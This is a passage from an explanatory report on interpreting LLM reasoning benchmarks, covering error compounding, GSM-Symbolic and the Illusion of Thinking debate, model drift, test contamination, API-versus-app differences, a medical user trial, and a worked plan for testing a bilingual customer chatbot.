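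sₙ = (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁)

Over a long task, the probability that the model is right approaches c / (c + ε), where c is the recovery rate and ε is the error rate. With an error rate of 1%, the model ends up right 9% of the time if its recovery rate is 0.1%, and 90% of the time if its recovery rate is 9%. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny because they count only cases in which a model reaches the right result by chance. That seems reasonable only for a model that doesn't check its work.

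A program outside the model can also correct errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

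Their system asks for one move at a time, each in a separate call to the model, and repeats the request until one answer is k votes ahead. It also throws out badly formatted replies, since a formatting error can be a sign of other mistakes. If only two answers compete and the right one has probability p, the vote picks it with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At 99% accuracy per vote, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without a mistake, while a lead of four gives a 99% chance. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error, using fairly small models with no built-in reasoning. A long task can therefore succeed even if single steps sometimes fail, but someone must first divide it into small steps, and at every step the right answer must be more likely than any wrong one.

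### Ten kinds of reasoning in December 2022

Bang and colleagues ran one of the first broad tests of ChatGPT's reasoning, checking its explanations as well as its answers. They reported that it averaged 63.41% accuracy on 634 samples in ten categories, and called it an "unreliable reasoner".

| Kind of reasoning | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical (letter patterns) | 30 of 30 | 100% |
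| Deductive | 56 of 60 | 93% |
| Commonsense | 80 of 90 | 89% |
| Abductive (finding the likeliest explanation) | 26 of 30 | 87% |
| Temporal | 26 of 30 | 87% |
| Causal | 24 of 30 | 80% |
| Inductive | 33 of 60 | 55% |
| Spatial | 87 of 184 | 47% |
| Mathematical | 13 of 30 | 43% |
| Multi-hop | 8 of 30 | 27% |

These figures add up to 383 right answers out of 574, or 67%. Reaching 634 samples and 63.41% requires counting 60 questions from a set called bAbI twice, once for each of the two prompts the team tried. When ChatGPT received only the premises and the question, it got 19 of the 30 deductive questions right and none of the 30 inductive ones. When the prompt asked for a reasonable inference, it got 28 deductive and 20 inductive questions right, and the table uses these results.

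The average also depends on how many questions each category contains. Spatial questions, on which ChatGPT did poorly, make up almost a third of the 574 questions. If every category counted equally, the average would be 71%. The mathematics score is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives it as 7 out of 30, not 13.

The individual categories are more informative, although most have only 30 questions. Sampling error means multi-hop accuracy could be anywhere from 14% to 44%, but ChatGPT was still clearly worse at multi-hop questions than at commonsense ones. On spatial questions, it got 17 of 20 right when they used compass directions but only 5 of 20 when they used clock positions, such as "W is at K's 3 o'clock". It may have had more trouble with the clock notation than with spatial reasoning.

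When the team tested GPT-4 in November 2023, it did better than ChatGPT on inductive, mathematical, multi-hop, temporal and spatial questions.

### Accuracy by operation

Tan and colleagues' much larger test also found that ChatGPT was weak on multi-hop questions and even weaker on counting. The last column covers questions that need no other kind of operation.

| Operation | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, this operation alone |
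|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 82.79% | 74.74% | 31.48% |
| Set operation | 79.70% | 70.00% | 60.22% |
| Filtering | 68.40% | 63.40% | 51.39% |
| Single-hop | 74.14% | 54.00% | 44.07% |
| Star-shaped | 60.91% | 47.43% | 50.75% |
| Multi-hop | 57.20% | 44.88% | 48.27% |
| Counting | 42.50% | 28.41% | 24.16% |

ChatGPT was not an improvement on every count. An earlier GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, beat it on comparison, multi-hop and star-shaped questions.

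The models had to answer from memory, so a low score on counting doesn't mean ChatGPT couldn't count. A model that hasn't memorised how many films a director has made has to recall every film to count them. If it has a 95% chance of recalling each of ten films, it recalls all ten only about 60% of the time. The grading was also stricter for numbers, because the program accepted no near matches. The reference answer itself may be wrong if the database is missing a film.

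ChatGPT got 45% of multi-hop questions right, which is higher than one might expect. If a model gets single facts right 54% of the time and the facts are independent, it should get both facts needed for a two-hop question right only 29% of the time. ChatGPT may have been more accurate on the subjects of those questions, or found some answers without following every hop.

Oddly, ChatGPT often seemed to do better when a question combined several operations. Tan and colleagues report scores of 31.48% for comparison alone and 74.74% for comparison combined with other operations. However, their scores for combined questions match, to the second decimal place, the scores they give elsewhere for all questions with each label, so they appear to have compared single-operation questions with a full set that includes them.

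Even if this comparison were corrected, it would not show that extra operations help, because it would still compare different questions. ChatGPT got 62.92% of yes/no questions right but only 30.70% of those with numerical answers, so if comparison-only questions mostly asked for numbers and the others mostly asked for a yes or no, that alone could produce a large gap. An extra condition can also act as a clue, as the date does in the question about Spielberg and Dreyfuss. A fair test would add an operation to a question and leave the rest unchanged.

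### What chain of thought adds

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if it has to answer at once, all the steps must fit into that computation. Chain of thought lets the model write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, DeepSeek-V3 without chain of thought failed at even four additions in one turn. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, completed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

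Tan and colleagues tried a simpler method inspired by chain of thought. They first asked the model for information about the key nouns in a question, then asked the question itself. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Type of question | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical answer | +30.62 | +20.00 |
| Counting | +35.78 | +11.11 |
| Filtering | +9.47 | +0.93 |
| Set operation | +7.82 | +2.05 |
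| Comparison | +0.45 | −1.88 |
| Star-shaped | −1.41 | +2.68 |
| Multi-hop | −1.47 | +2.82 |

The large gain on counting questions may have come from the first reply listing the items, which the model could then count. For multi-hop questions, the first reply may have covered only the people and things named in the question. A first reply about *Jaws*, for example, might include Spielberg's name but not his birthplace. This way of prompting didn't improve answers to multi-hop questions, but another form of chain of thought might.

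Bang and colleagues saw a similar benefit in a drawing task. They asked ChatGPT to write code that draws 50 national flags. When it wrote the code directly, 62% of the flags had four or more errors. When it described each flag in words first, the share fell to 32%.

### Multiplication and pattern matching

Researchers disagree about whether models fail on long problems because they lack a general method or because they make mistakes in applying one. Much of the dispute concerns arithmetic and puzzles, which require no outside facts.

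Dziri and colleagues argued in 2023 that models lack the method for solving multi-step problems. ChatGPT got only 55% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and GPT-4 got 59%. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications to see whether practice would help. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions didn't fix this, and neither did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

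The models also seemed to be matching patterns. They often got the first and last digits of a product right when the rest was wrong. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers (a number ending in 3 times one ending in 7 always ends in 1), so a model can learn it as a separate rule. Steps that appeared often in the training data were also more common in right answers than in wrong ones.

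In one test, the trained model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit ones, a size it had not seen in training. The written working contained at least one mistake for 82.3% of its correct final answers. A tester who looks only at final answers would miss these mistakes, and a reader of the working could wrongly assume it explains the answer.

This is good evidence about GPT-3, and the low scores show that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had not mastered multiplication in 2023. The paper's broader argument, that models of this type must fail as problems get longer, depends on the compounding formula and on the assumption that recovery is rare. Lawsen (2025) objects in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that this argument treats models as unable to notice and adapt to their own limits. Meyerson and colleagues' system made a million correct moves, which shows that a larger system can avoid the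 decline even if the model inside it still makes mistakes.

### School problems with changed details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) asked whether models solve school mathematics problems or recognise them. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test, into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions from each template, 5,000 questions in all, and tested 25 models.

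On the original questions, 21 of the 25 models scored near or above the top of their range for the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. The researchers, most of them at Apple, suggested that some of the original questions had been in the training data. They concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training and do not reason logically.

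They also made questions longer while keeping the rest nearly the same, a fairer comparison that Tan and colleagues' study lacked. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, so 60 minutes cost $36. If the price drops to $0.50 after ten minutes, the call costs $31. If it drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 reduces that to $18. Every model's accuracy fell with each added condition. Errors compounding over more steps would also lower accuracy, so the decline alone doesn't show that the models were matching patterns.

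In its best-known test, GSM-Symbolic added irrelevant details to math word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, lost more than 65% of its accuracy on such questions, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Including eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt generally didn't restore accuracy.

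Later work weakened the evidence about changed names and numbers. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, chance alone would produce a spread of about 18 points in its scores across 50 sets of 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it striking that one model's scores on 50 such sets differed by more than 12 points. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses their study as a case study in basic statistics.

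Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for the shared templates. Only eight showed a significant change in accuracy. The new versions of the questions contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, and adjusting for this removed the significance in half of those cases. Five of the eight models also showed no significant change with any of four other prompt formats.

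With only 100 original questions, a real drop could fail to reach statistical significance. But 21 of 25 models doing better on the originals is also weaker evidence of a drop than it seems, because all of them answered the same 100 questions.

Długosz and colleagues did not test the effect of irrelevant details, but *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) did, using GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new details for about 1,000 problems. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. They then used GPT-5.5 to check which details were truly irrelevant. Only 117 of 945 passed, and on those the models' accuracy fell by at most two points, which could be chance.

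Some of the rejected details clearly matter. In one, three of a basketball player's shots were "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which would change the score. A model that adjusts its answer for this is interpreting the question correctly. But the filter may also have removed details that are irrelevant but confusing, which the test needs. A second model, used as the filter, approved 36% of the details instead of 12%, though the drop in accuracy still disappeared. The defence also doesn't cover the kiwi question, because smaller kiwis still count towards the total.

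### Puzzles that get too long

Apple researchers returned to the question in June 2025 with reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles with adjustable difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi, to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini.

On the easiest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the correct algorithm made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had no reasoning ability that carried over to harder problems.

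Lawsen's reply, written largely by Claude Opus, makes three objections.

One objection concerns the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a full list of moves for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit. Models sometimes stopped early with a note about avoiding a long answer, and the grading program counted this as failure. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that the models already failed at eight disks, which take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. The first mistake typically came around move 40, so the limit can't explain the collapse.

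Another criticism concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the test was plainly wrong to count models as failing when they didn't solve it. The revised paper uses only smaller puzzles and argues that the finding stands because most models failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

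Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing the moves, and reports very high accuracy, but notes that there were too few trials for firm conclusions. The program is a standard exercise for students, so a model could have memorised it. Still, a user who wanted the puzzle solved would be better off with the program.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested some of these objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of long answers, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without finishing. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs in a four-person boat. It also easily solved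 the puzzles with a two-person boat, on which Shojaee and colleagues still relied. It did worst with four or five pairs in a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work.

Compounding errors would explain some of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. If a model gets each move right 99.3% of the time regardless of the number of disks, it solves the five-disk puzzle about 80% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 17% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle less than once in a thousand attempts.

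A constant error rate doesn't fully explain these failures, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake within 50 moves on the 12-disk puzzle but got through more than 100 moves on the 10-disk one. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it still failed, so random word choice wasn't the cause.

Sinha and colleagues consider such failures mistakes in execution rather than planning, since a model that starts a long solution correctly must know the plan. That seems right for the Tower of Hanoi, but the distinction matters more to researchers than to users, who get a wrong answer either way.

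### What newer models have overtaken

Some language models can now sustain long, original reasoning. In July 2025, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and each solution was a proof that would fail if a necessary step was wrong. In 2026, AI solved famous open problems, and in November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI that could not have been copied from training data.

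These successes show that models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen, but they don't prove that ChatGPT will get a given three-step question right. The models that achieved them can be given far more time and many more attempts than in an ordinary chat, and people can check a proof before relying on it.

A measured limit can become obsolete within months. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things out. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

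That score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), so comparing that score with Astra's 100% would wrongly rank Astra higher. The adapted setup shows what Astra can do with the right support, but the standard one is fairer for comparing models. A company that plans to use Astra should find out which setup its own software resembles.

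### Failures measured in 2026

Długosz and colleagues published their paper in May 2026, but the eight models whose accuracy changed significantly were all small open models from 2023 and 2024, such as Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. The researchers left out OpenAI's models because of the cost and for practical reasons. Their results help to judge the 2024 study but provide almost no evidence about ChatGPT now.

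*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* gives more current evidence because it tested Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model when the tests began in March, though Anthropic has since released stronger ones. Before the filtering, the extra details still caused a large drop in accuracy. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the details were, but it matters in practice because real requests often include details that may or may not be relevant. A user can avoid the problem by stating which details to ignore.

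Among these results, only Astra's score on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup describes a current OpenAI model, and it was almost 30 points short of perfect. Since the same model scored 100% with different support, the shortfall can't be due only to a lack of reasoning ability. But ChatGPT's users don't choose the software around the model, so they may see failures that a better setup would have prevented.

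## Applying published results to the model in use today

Published results usually describe a model that OpenAI has since replaced. They can still help someone choose a model now, but the reader has to work out which model the researchers tested, whether the test was sound, and how closely the test conditions match the product people use.

### Which model, and when

The details to look for in any study are the exact model, the test date, the settings, and whether the researchers used the app or the API. Many papers omit some of these. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract such details from 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the papers whose full text they could read, only 18.4% gave the test date. Among those full-text papers that covered models able to reason before answering, 21.2% said whether reasoning was on.

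Models are often more than a year old by the time results about them are published. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) covered 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 and found that the newest model in each had a median age of 474 days at publication. The median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. In 2026, 97% of the publications appeared after the developer had released a successor to the newest model, excluding the few for which Gabashvili could not identify a successor.

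The time since publication adds to this delay. If a paper came out in June 2025 with that year's median delay, the newest model it covers dates from about December 2023. Someone who reads the paper in December 2026 is learning about a three-year-old model.

Peer review causes only part of the delay. Of the journal articles whose model had been superseded by publication, 80.6% were already out of date when the journal received them. The median model was 299 days old then, and the journals took a median of 137 more days. Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, covered models with a median age of 218 days, so they are a better source on recent models. Health research makes up much of the sample, and Gabashvili used different methods to find papers in different years, so the trend is less certain than the overall delay.

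In medicine, the most rigorous studies tend to test the oldest models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average age of the models in medical papers rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026. In randomised trials the median was 21 months, and only half of the trials specified the version.

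Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in randomised trials to the choice of models rather than the length of the trials. They found that 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updates, while trials of families still in development lagged no more than other studies did. However, only 22 trials tested families still in development, and a slow trial may well have started with a model that was current at the time.

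Abstracts often omit the model and settings tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general. In their invented example, an abstract reports that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" when the researchers had tested GPT-4o mini with no reasoning, tools or web search. It helps to check which model and settings were tested before deciding whether a conclusion applies to a current model.

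Some papers give too little information about the model they tested to apply their results to the one in use today. Gringras and Salahshoor counted 185 papers, out of 3,868 from 2026, in which the best model was GPT-3.5 or older. But only 33 of the 185 named such a model. Most of the others said just "ChatGPT", so Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume a version.

### Whether ability or only behaviour changed

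A newer model can score differently because it has gained or lost an ability, or because it responds differently to the same prompt. These two causes are hard to tell apart, as a dispute about prime numbers shows.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (July 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. They asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some enthusiasts took the study as proof of a decline they had noticed themselves, and headline writers asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

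Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always printed "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always printed "composite" (not prime) would have scored zero. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot nearly always labeled them prime, while the June snapshot nearly always labeled them composite. In October, Chen and colleagues published a revised version that added 500 composite numbers of their own. The table comes from their breakdown of GPT-4's answers.

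| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Right on 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Right on all 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answered "prime" | 63.5% | 1.3% |

A changed default answer explains nearly all of the fall on primes, since the June snapshot called almost every number composite.

Narayanan and Kapoor judged both snapshots "equally awful", which doesn't fit the March snapshot's 84.0%. The two teams used different composite numbers. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, so none of theirs could be recognised as composite by its last digit.

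A program that called every number ending in an even digit or 5 composite, and every other number prime, would score about 84% on Chen and colleagues' set. So although the March snapshot did better than the June one, it may have been good only at spotting easy composites and unable to test for primes in general.

The most likely reason for the loss is that GPT-4 stopped writing out its steps. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, although the prompt still asked for them. When Chen and colleagues removed that request, the March snapshot scored 59.6% and the June snapshot 51.0%, so most of the March snapshot's lead depended on the written steps.

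Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a change in behaviour rather than capability. They argue that a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, and that the cheaper tuning afterwards changes which capabilities it displays. One test would be to prompt the June snapshot to write out its working. If its accuracy recovered, that would show it still had the ability. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the distinction is little help to a user whose prompt has stopped working.

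Chen and colleagues' other results included both gains and declines. GPT-3.5 improved on the prime test from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 rose from 1.2% to 37.8% on a set of multi-hop questions, though the March score is so low that a formatting problem seems a likelier cause than a lack of knowledge. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52.0% to 10.0%, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that the newer snapshot had added text around the code, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. GPT-4's score on medical exam questions fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, but with only 340 questions, that drop could be chance.

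None of this supports the claim that ChatGPT's performance "degrades with time", which the survey by Liu and colleagues lists as a key finding. Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse.

Someone comparing an old score with a new one can look for the same problem by checking whether the share of "yes" answers, the length of the replies or their format has changed. If so, the model may be responding differently to the prompt, and trying two or three other prompts will show whether its ability has changed too.

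### Whether the model had seen the questions

Old tests become less informative with each new model because their questions have had more time to end up in the training data, a problem known as contamination. Mao and colleagues warned in 2023 that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether ChatGPT had been trained on the public test sets.

Researchers may have added to the problem by running their tests. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the first year after ChatGPT's launch. In 90 of them, the researchers had entered their questions on the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's policy at the time let it train on those conversations, but not on data sent through the API. The paper estimates that these 90 studies exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 test sets.

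Balloccu and colleagues may have overestimated the total, because they assumed that a team had used a whole test set unless its paper mentioned a sample. Exposure also doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the items. Users could opt out, although Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of these researchers had. Some of the prompts included the right answers, which would make them especially useful as training data.

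Outsiders can't easily check for contamination, meaning that the model was trained on the test questions. One method is to ask the model to reproduce test items, but this detects only near-verbatim memory, and training on a question can raise a score without leaving the model able to recite it. Some developers also filter out responses that closely match the training data, which can hide memorized items.

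Contamination usually pushes scores up, so a poor result on an old public test is more convincing than a good one. A rise in scores between 2023 and 2026 on the same public questions could reflect better ability, exposure to the questions, or both. New questions avoid this problem as long as they stay private. Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks, recommend keeping part of a test private for this reason. They also suggest that the published part include a canary string, a unique run of characters that helps developers find the test and leave it out of their training data.

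### Whether the test measures what it claims

A test free of contamination may still not measure what it is meant to measure. In Bean and colleagues' review, 78.2% of benchmarks came with a definition of what they were intended to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured what was intended. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% relied at least partly on artificial ones, such as questions about the beliefs of people in an invented conversation. These percentages are rough because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

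A reader can check a test by asking how a model might fail it despite having the ability being tested. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a machine-readable format such as JSON, in which a single misplaced bracket can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. ChatGPT's score of 0.6% on reading questions with Hindi instructions probably came from a similar format mismatch.

It is just as important to ask how a model could pass a test without the ability being tested. In an extreme case, the first version of the prime test, a model could pass by always giving the same answer. The problem is subtler with GSM8K, a school mathematics test whose creators present it as a measure of reasoning. Its problems also require careful reading and accurate arithmetic, so a higher score could come from improvement in any of the three skills. Bean and colleagues consider the test generally valid for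 school mathematics but suggest measuring how much each skill contributes.

Whether a test is valid also depends on how the model will be used. A medical licensing exam may measure medical knowledge well, and a hospital might reasonably want that knowledge in a model that drafts notes for doctors. The same score is much less useful for judging a model that talks to patients.

### The model in the test and the model in the product

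Researchers mostly test models through the API rather than the app that most of the public uses. Wang and Baumann (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared the two for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and answers agreed with an earlier run 2.1 points more often. For ChatGPT, switching from the API to the app lowered accuracy about as much as going back from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.3.

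A gap of 3.4 points matters more when a model makes few errors. If a model is right 90% of the time through the API and 86.6% of the time in the app, app users get about a third more wrong answers than the published score suggests.

Subtracting 3.4 points from every API score would not fix this, because the gap varies in size and direction. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which models rated the credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. Three months later, under the same model name, the API score was still 75, but 13 of 15 web runs gave the claim zero. In the same round, Gemini 3 Pro scored the claim higher on the web (36) than through the API (15).

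A model's responses to vulnerable users can also differ between the API and the chat app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and that it suggested seeking help 40 times as often in the app. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so a gap measured on one model may not apply to the next.

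The app's hidden instructions, web search, notes from earlier chats and automatic choice of model could all cause such differences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes the app switching between GPT-5.5 Instant and Thinking. When it did, a test of Thinking alone would not have shown what users got.

Which model answers also depends on the user's plan and workspace settings, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. In August 2026, OpenAI changed the default for free users, a change The Decoder described as giving them more chats with a weaker model. According to OpenAI (2026), ChatGPT Voice uses a separate model, GPT-Live, to run the conversation. Since September, Voice has been able to hand searches and reasoning over to one of two other models, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6.

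The safest approach is to test the model in the form its users will use. A study of the public would test the app on the plan most users have. A company that builds its own chatbot on the API would test that chatbot with the company's instructions and documents included.

### What happens when people use it

In most tests the question contains everything the model needs. In practice, people often leave things out, and they may misread or ignore a good answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial at Oxford to measure how much this matters, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

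Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios, name conditions they might have, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

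When the models were given the full scenario directly, without a human user, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the control group. The table shows where the information was lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
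| Model's replies to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred partly because people left out important details, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

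The second loss occurred when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were relevant. People were not very good at picking out the relevant ones, since their final lists were hardly more accurate.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a longer list is more likely to contain at least one relevant condition, and people listed only 1.33 on average. But there was also a smaller gap in choosing what to do, where everyone gave a single answer. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, while people who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

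Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with the results of the conversations. Language models playing the patients got better results than the human participants did, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

The participants were not ill, and people worried about their own symptoms might give more detail or read the replies more carefully. All three models are also old, and a newer one might ask better questions. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to GPT-6.2, but the trial is strong evidence that a model's score on its own can't replace a test with users.

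### A worked case: customer questions in English and Hindi

Suppose a firm that sells kitchen appliances wants ChatGPT to answer customers' questions in English and Hindi, starting in December 2026. It plans a chatbot that sends questions to GPT-6.2 Sol through the API, along with the relevant pages from its manuals and returns policy. Its only evidence is a folder of studies from 2023.

The firm can't predict its own score from those studies. ChatGPT's 21% in Hindi, for example, was the score of a GPT-3.5 snapshot answering general knowledge questions from memory, and the grading program may have rejected many correct replies. The firm will use a much newer model, supply the facts, ask different questions and have people grade the answers. Each of these changes could move the score by many points, and nobody has measured their combined effect. The gap between the languages might have closed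 or might persist in a different form.

The old findings are still useful as a list of things that might go wrong.

| Finding from 2023 | What the firm should test |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT scored 66% in English and 21% in Hindi on nearly the same questions | The same questions in both languages, graded by people who read both |
| Hindi instructions often lowered scores on Hindi questions | The chatbot's instructions in English and in Hindi |
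| GPT-3.5 recognised 27% of unanswerable questions | Questions that the firm's documents don't answer |
| One question in five was right in some wordings and wrong in others | Customers' own wording, with spelling mistakes and Hindi typed in Latin letters |
| ChatGPT often gave up a right answer when a user objected | A mistaken objection after a sample of right answers |
| GPT-4's default answer changed within three months | Equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, repeated after updates |

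#### The test

The firm collects 300 questions from its customers' emails and chats, half in English and half in Hindi. Translators then translate each one into the other language, so that both sets include original questions. The documents contain answers to 240 of the questions. For the other 60, such as whether a discontinued blender fits a new jug, the right response is to say that the information isn't available and offer to pass the customer to a person.

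The firm asks the chatbot each question five times in each language over a week, starting a new conversation each time. The chatbot runs with the same instructions, documents and reasoning setting that customers will get, and the firm saves every reply with its date and model name. Grading the 3,000 answers by hand takes 25 hours at 30 seconds each, which is manageable for a first test and avoids having to check an automatic judge in two languages. The graders mark each reply as right, wrong or an unnecessary refusal, because a wrong answer about a guarantee costs the firm more than a handover to its staff.

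#### The margin of error

The firm can work out the margin from its own results. Each question gets a score from 0 to 1, which is the share of its five answers that were right. If s is the standard deviation of the 300 scores, the 95% margin for the average is:

1.96 × s / √300

For example, if s is 0.27, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. The next table shows roughly what to expect in each language, assuming answers vary between runs about as much as in the programming tests Zhou and colleagues analysed.

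| Accuracy | 300 questions, asked once | 300 questions, asked five times |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | ± 5.2 points | ± 4.7 points |
| 80% | ± 4.5 points | ± 4.1 points |
| 90% | ± 3.4 points | ± 3.1 points |
| 95% | ± 2.5 points | ± 2.2 points |

The repeats narrow the margin only slightly, as expected from the variance formula for repeated questions. The firm needs the repeats mainly to find which questions get different answers on different days. The result for the 60 unanswerable questions is much less precise, with a margin of about nine points at 80%.

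To compare the languages, the firm subtracts each question's Hindi score from its English score and applies the same formula to the differences. Suppose the model scores 91% in English and 84% in Hindi, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.35. The gap is 7 points, give or take 4, so the model really is less accurate in Hindi on this kind of question.

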